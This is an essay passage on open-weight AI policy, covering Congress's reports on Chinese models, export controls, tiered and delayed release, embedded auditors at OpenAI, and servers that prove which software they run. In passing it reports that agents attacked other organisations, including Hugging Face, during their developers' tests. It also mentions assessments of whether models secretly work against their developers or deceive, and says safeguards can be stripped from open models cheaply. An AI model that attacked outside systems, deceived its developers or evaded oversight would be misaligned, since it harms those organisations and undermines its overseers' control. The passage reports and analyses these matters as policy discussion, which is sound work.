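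The government appears to have treated openness mainly as an economic advantage. The exemption doesn't seem to rest on a belief that open models are safe or already well overseen. Ramkumar describes the framework as an attempt to make AI safer without slowing innovation, and MacCarthy credits the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of smaller companies. By including open models at the frontier in the framework, the government would also recognise their risk.

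### The House report on Chinese models

In Congress, the argument is mostly about where open models come from. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

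The chairmen compare the models to telephone network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report, the chairmen warn that a model is even harder to trace, because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

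They also worry about misuse. They write that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars, and that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If their account of the attack is correct, it links an open-weight model to a serious attack more directly than the evidence available when Nathan Lambert discussed GLM-5.3 in early October. It still doesn't show that the attacker would have failed with a different model.

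*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on China, considers whether American organisations have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. It contains 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product, much as a food label lists ingredients. They also want systematic tests of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work or sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, but they want the United States to build its own open-weight models.

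So the chairmen treat openness as a risk in Chinese models and as part of the remedy in American ones. These positions conflict less than they seem to if the main danger is dependence on a rival government or a tendency that a developer has hidden in the model. But a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers depends on the developer much less than a carrier depended on Huawei for spare parts and updates. The chairmen report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, but such a restriction would not affect existing copies.

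Their proposal to test Chinese models also relies on openness as a form of oversight, although they don't present it that way. CAISI could control the conditions of its GLM-5.2 tests only because Z.ai had published the weights.

The recommendations are not law. A bill that advanced in Congress in September is milder and would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table" and that there is also talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

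### What export controls can reach

The June directive against Fable 5 showed how quickly an export control can close a hosted model, because one company controlled access to it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints and before the weights are public. Officials can restrict exports of the chips that developers need for training and require a licence before a company sends unpublished weights abroad, but after publication there is no single exporter to stop.

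Earlier American policy accepted this limit. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. An export licence would have changed nothing for those models, because anyone abroad could already download them. The exclusion did not mean that openness made them safer. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so there was no test of whether controlling only closed weights would have worked.

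The US government tried to control published software more strictly in the 1990s, when it classed strong encryption programs as munitions and restricted their export. Programmers got around the restriction by printing source code in books, which they could legally export. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but it later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed its controls soon afterwards. Developers of open-weight models might also argue that their weights are protected speech, but it isn't obvious that a court would extend that protection to billions of numbers that no human can read.

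A rule that required developers to check every person who downloads a model would effectively end open release. Just Security published an argument that such controls would destroy open access, probably hold back American developers, and do little about misuse inside the United States. The last point is important because export controls restrict transfers abroad and would not stop an American criminal from getting a model at home.

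Controls on a foreign developer don't automatically cover its models either. The Commerce Department has put Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to the company but doesn't by itself prevent them from downloading the models it gives away. Some people expected similar action against other Chinese developers for allegedly training on the outputs of American models, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that none had followed by October.

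MacCarthy would go further than export controls and ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that most people get them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Like gun laws and laws against child abuse images, a ban would drive the forbidden models underground, and fewer people would use them.

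A ban would probably keep a dangerous model away from most companies and many amateurs. It would work less well against a capable criminal gang, because GLM-5.3 fits on an ordinary portable drive and a company that rents out processors can't easily tell which model a customer is running. Small security teams that use the model to defend themselves would also lose it, since they are more likely than criminals to obey the ban.

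MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies and servers are the harder problem, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate on it. A safety test can prevent a release only if somebody has the power to stop the developer before it publishes the weights. For GLM-5.3 and most of its closest open rivals, that power belongs to the Chinese government.

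## Is there a workable middle between free release and a closed service?

A developer that doesn't want to publish a model's weights can still give outsiders more access than a chat window provides. It can publish only its weaker models, let approved auditors examine the stronger ones, prove to users which software its servers run, or publish each model once it is no longer the latest. Companies already do all of this to some extent, mostly on terms they set.

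### Release by tier

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that the more dangerous a system is, the less freely people should be able to get it. They describe three tiers:

| Tier | Intended users | Weights | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Public | None needed |
| 2: Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Public for weaker systems, restricted for stronger ones | Users register, with stricter checks as capability rises |
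| 3: Frontier | Vetted organisations | Not public | Identified users and a record of every use |

An assessor rates each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people will use it, and its stated purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a model's test scores put it in tier 2, and its developer offers it to schools, which suggests tier 1. If the model can also work for long periods with authority to act on other systems, its autonomy alone can put it in tier 3.

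This rule is cautious, but a model's autonomy depends partly on the software around it. Someone could download a tier 2 model and build it into an agent that belongs in tier 3, and by then nobody could withdraw the weights.

Toh and Jain give no figure for the boundary between tiers 2 and 3. They consider the amount of computing used in training only a rough guide, and want tests of dangerous abilities to count most. They propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, assign the tiers and that an international organisation publish the criteria. They concede that the scheme would concentrate the most capable AI in fewer hands and that some developers would publish their weights anyway.

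The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, leaves more of the decision to the developer. It uses green, yellow and red risk zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, because the risk would be acceptable even if people removed the model's refusals. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone, the developer suspends the release. An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, since the developer will have fewer ways to control it.

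For specific dangers such as hacking and biological threats, the two organisations refer to limits in a companion document. But they also want the developer to make an overall judgement based on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-funded team could get out of it by fine-tuning, and how well society could cope. A model could therefore be too dangerous for one country and acceptable for another. A developer can't confine published weights to the countries that are ready for them, so it would have to consider the least prepared country.

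Concordia AI and Z.ai present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. The two-week delay in releasing its weights gave defenders some warning, but many maintainers need longer to fix a single flaw. OpenAI moved more slowly with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse.

*Beyond the Binary*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommends that AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and testing methods. If a model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download the weights, as some medical databases do with patients' data.

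Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Somebody posted them on the internet about a week later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approved researcher has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year. With 20 researchers, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 500, it is:

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

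So this method works best for small groups, and even then one leak has the same effect as full release. *Beyond the Binary* also suggests a sandbox, where researchers can experiment with a model without getting its raw weights. That greatly reduces the risk of a leak, but whoever runs the sandbox can limit the experiments or end them.

Staged release is already a voluntary practice, but an official system of tiers, with an independent body to assign them, is still a proposal.

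### Auditors inside the company

An auditor can examine a model's weights without the developer publishing them. The auditor can then look for abilities and knowledge that the model's answers don't reveal, while the weights stay out of reach of people who want to remove its refusals. American courts have similarly used protective orders to let defence experts read secret code.

METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of how much a company would show an outsider. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, within limits they agreed in advance. In a letter of 9 September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period. It also asked whether the company had refused any request from METR or Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

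On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Ten days later the company published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before the assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Allowing time for repairs is normal in computer security, but it is less usual for the organisation being examined to write the examiners' principles.

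### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not explain what they had done. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

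The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, adds that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

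Wang said the company's reason for dismissing her was her access to an executive's email. She said she was given the access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said senior people knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny leaking information to the press.

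Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers are defending their own conduct. A company may have good reasons to keep some information from an auditor it has invited. But METR relied on employees whom OpenAI could dismiss, and by the researchers' account those employees had to work out the rules as they went. Korbak and colleagues worry that the people still at OpenAI will now be afraid to speak. An auditor who relies on talking to staff would then learn less, even if the dismissals were justified.

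If OpenAI had published the weights, METR could have tested the model without anyone's permission, but would still have needed the company's records to find out what the agents had done at Hugging Face. The four freedoms cover the program and don't entitle anyone to those records, so publishing the weights can't fully replace an auditor with access to the company.

### What the auditors got

The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow auditors' access. OpenAI did not end the work, and on 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

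| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The inside of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
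| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, starting in early December |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the group's staff, decides on any request for more access, and may ask the group to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because agents have already attacked other organisations during their developers' own tests.

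The agreement does protect Transluce's independence in some ways. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will disclose which requests the company refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Apollo Research won similar rights, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the limits on its work as essential. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

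NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI is voluntarily letting credible organisations do useful work, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise. Nothing published so far shows that the dismissals caused the narrower access, and because the promise was voluntary, OpenAI was free to decide how much of it to keep.

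Researchers who investigate a hosted model without an invitation have less protection. Providers' terms often forbid getting around safeguards, so a researcher who tests those safeguards may lose an account or be sued. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who acted in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. That October, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for AI research similar to the one for research on car software. It reasoned that many of the obstacles came from companies' terms and control of accounts, and that an exemption would not remove them.

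A safe harbour wouldn't give anyone the weights, and it wouldn't protect an employee who talks to an auditor. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It doesn't expressly protect employees who tell a private evaluator such as METR.

### Servers that prove what they run

Users of a hosted service normally have to trust the provider's description of its software. Apple tried to reduce this need for trust with Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. In simplified form, it works like this:

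1. Apple computes a fingerprint of each version of the server software. This is a short code that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. Apple puts the fingerprint in a public log and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.
3. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software it has loaded. A security chip then signs a statement containing the resulting fingerprint and an encryption key. The secret key that makes the signature stays inside the chip.
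4. Before sending a request, the iPhone checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprint is in the public log. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
5. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only a server it has checked can read it.

Apple can add entries to the log but can't secretly change old ones. A log of this kind combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single code represents the whole log. Altering an old entry would change this code, so anyone who had kept the earlier code could detect the change. A phone can check almost instantly that an entry belongs to a log of a million, because the check takes only about 20 intermediate codes (2²⁰ is roughly a million).

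Apple designed the system to protect privacy. To send one customer's requests to a server with spying software, Apple would have to list that software where researchers might find it. A provider could use the same method to prove which model it was running by logging a fingerprint of the weights. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, because a customer could check that a hosting company was running the published version of Olmo 3 and not a cheaper or altered one.

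But a fingerprint only identifies a model. It wouldn't reveal a bias the model learned in training, and by itself it wouldn't have revealed the covert limits that Claude Fable 5 had at launch. Somebody still has to examine the software, and Apple has published the source code for only some of it. If Apple published the rest, reproducible builds would help connect the source code to the logged fingerprint.

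Users also have to trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail on Intel and AMD server processors that offer similar signed statements. With physical access to a machine and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted signing keys that would let an attacker forge those statements. Apple uses different chips, so the attack doesn't show that its system is broken. But the operator of a hosted service has physical access to the servers, and Apple also designs its own chips.

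Even a perfect proof would give users none of the four freedoms. They could refuse to send data to a server whose software had changed, but they couldn't restore the old version.

### Older models, published later

A developer could also keep a model closed while it is new and publish the weights later. The Business Source License is a precedent from ordinary software. Each version of a program released under it becomes free software after at most four years.

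Elon Musk's company xAI did something similar in August 2025, when it published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024. Musk promised that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. But even this delayed release was not free, because the licence forbids using Grok 2.5 to train most other models. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That would make later publication possible, but Anthropic hasn't promised to publish them.

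Delaying a model's release reduces how much it adds to the risk of hacking. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, a closed model published after 18 months would match abilities that had been openly available for about a year. This depends on other developers continuing to publish their models. If governments stopped them, the delayed release could be the first to make those abilities openly available.

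The argument is weaker for biology. Maintainers can patch software during an 18-month delay, but the delay wouldn't make people immune to a new disease. Before releasing a model, a developer would need evidence that defences such as vaccines or checks on orders for synthetic DNA had improved, and might have to keep some models closed indefinitely.

Unlike the other arrangements, delayed release gives developers a reason to describe a model honestly today, because they know anyone will be able to examine it in two years. Users could also keep a model after its provider retired it, as many users of GPT-4o wanted to. No general rule requires developers to publish old models, so for now delayed release depends on the company's goodwill.

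### What each arrangement provides

| Arrangement | The four freedoms | Seeing | Correcting | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers or stages | All four for models in the open tier, if the licence is free; few or none above it | Everyone can examine the weaker models; approved users can examine some of the others | Users can change the models they may download | The provider can withdraw only the restricted models |
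| Approved auditors | None for users | Auditors see much more than the public does | The developer decides whether to act on their advice | Auditors have no power to stop a model unless a law gives it to them |
| Verifiable service | None | Users can confirm which software is running, but not that it is good | Only the provider can make changes | The provider can switch the service off; users can leave |
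| Delayed release | All four, late, if the licence is free | Everyone, late | Everyone, late | The provider can do so until publication; afterwards nobody can stop every copy |

Staged releases, auditing pilots and Apple's service exist today. Official tiers and a general legal safe harbour are proposals. Delayed release happens occasionally, when a company chooses it.

### Can inspectors make users free?

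The free software movement objects that letting chosen inspectors examine a model doesn't make its users free. An inspector may discover that the model flatters people, but users still can't change it, keep an older version or ask someone they trust more to inspect it. The dispute at OpenAI strengthens this objection, because the company can narrow access that depends on its permission or dismiss the employees who make that access useful.

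The reply is that the public needs oversight more than each user needs control. After the break-in, Hugging Face needed someone with access to OpenAI's records, not a right to modify the model. An inspector can also look for dangerous abilities without giving everyone else access to them. People whom someone else's model might harm benefit more from this oversight than from the four freedoms, which they may never use.

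But this reply is only about inspecting AI systems and stopping them. It offers little to a user with an ordinary complaint, such as a model that has become worse at their language, because an inspector of catastrophic risks has no reason to deal with it. The reply also assumes that inspectors are independent, but OpenAI chose its four assessors and decides what more they may see. The California panel's proposal to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies would weaken that control, especially if the law also gave auditors a right to records and protected employees who spoke to them.

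A developer could also combine the arrangements by admitting auditors before launch, proving to users which model it was serving, and publishing the weights two years later unless the danger was still too great. Once the weights were public, anyone with the skill and the computers could check the auditors' work by looking for faults they had missed or concealed.
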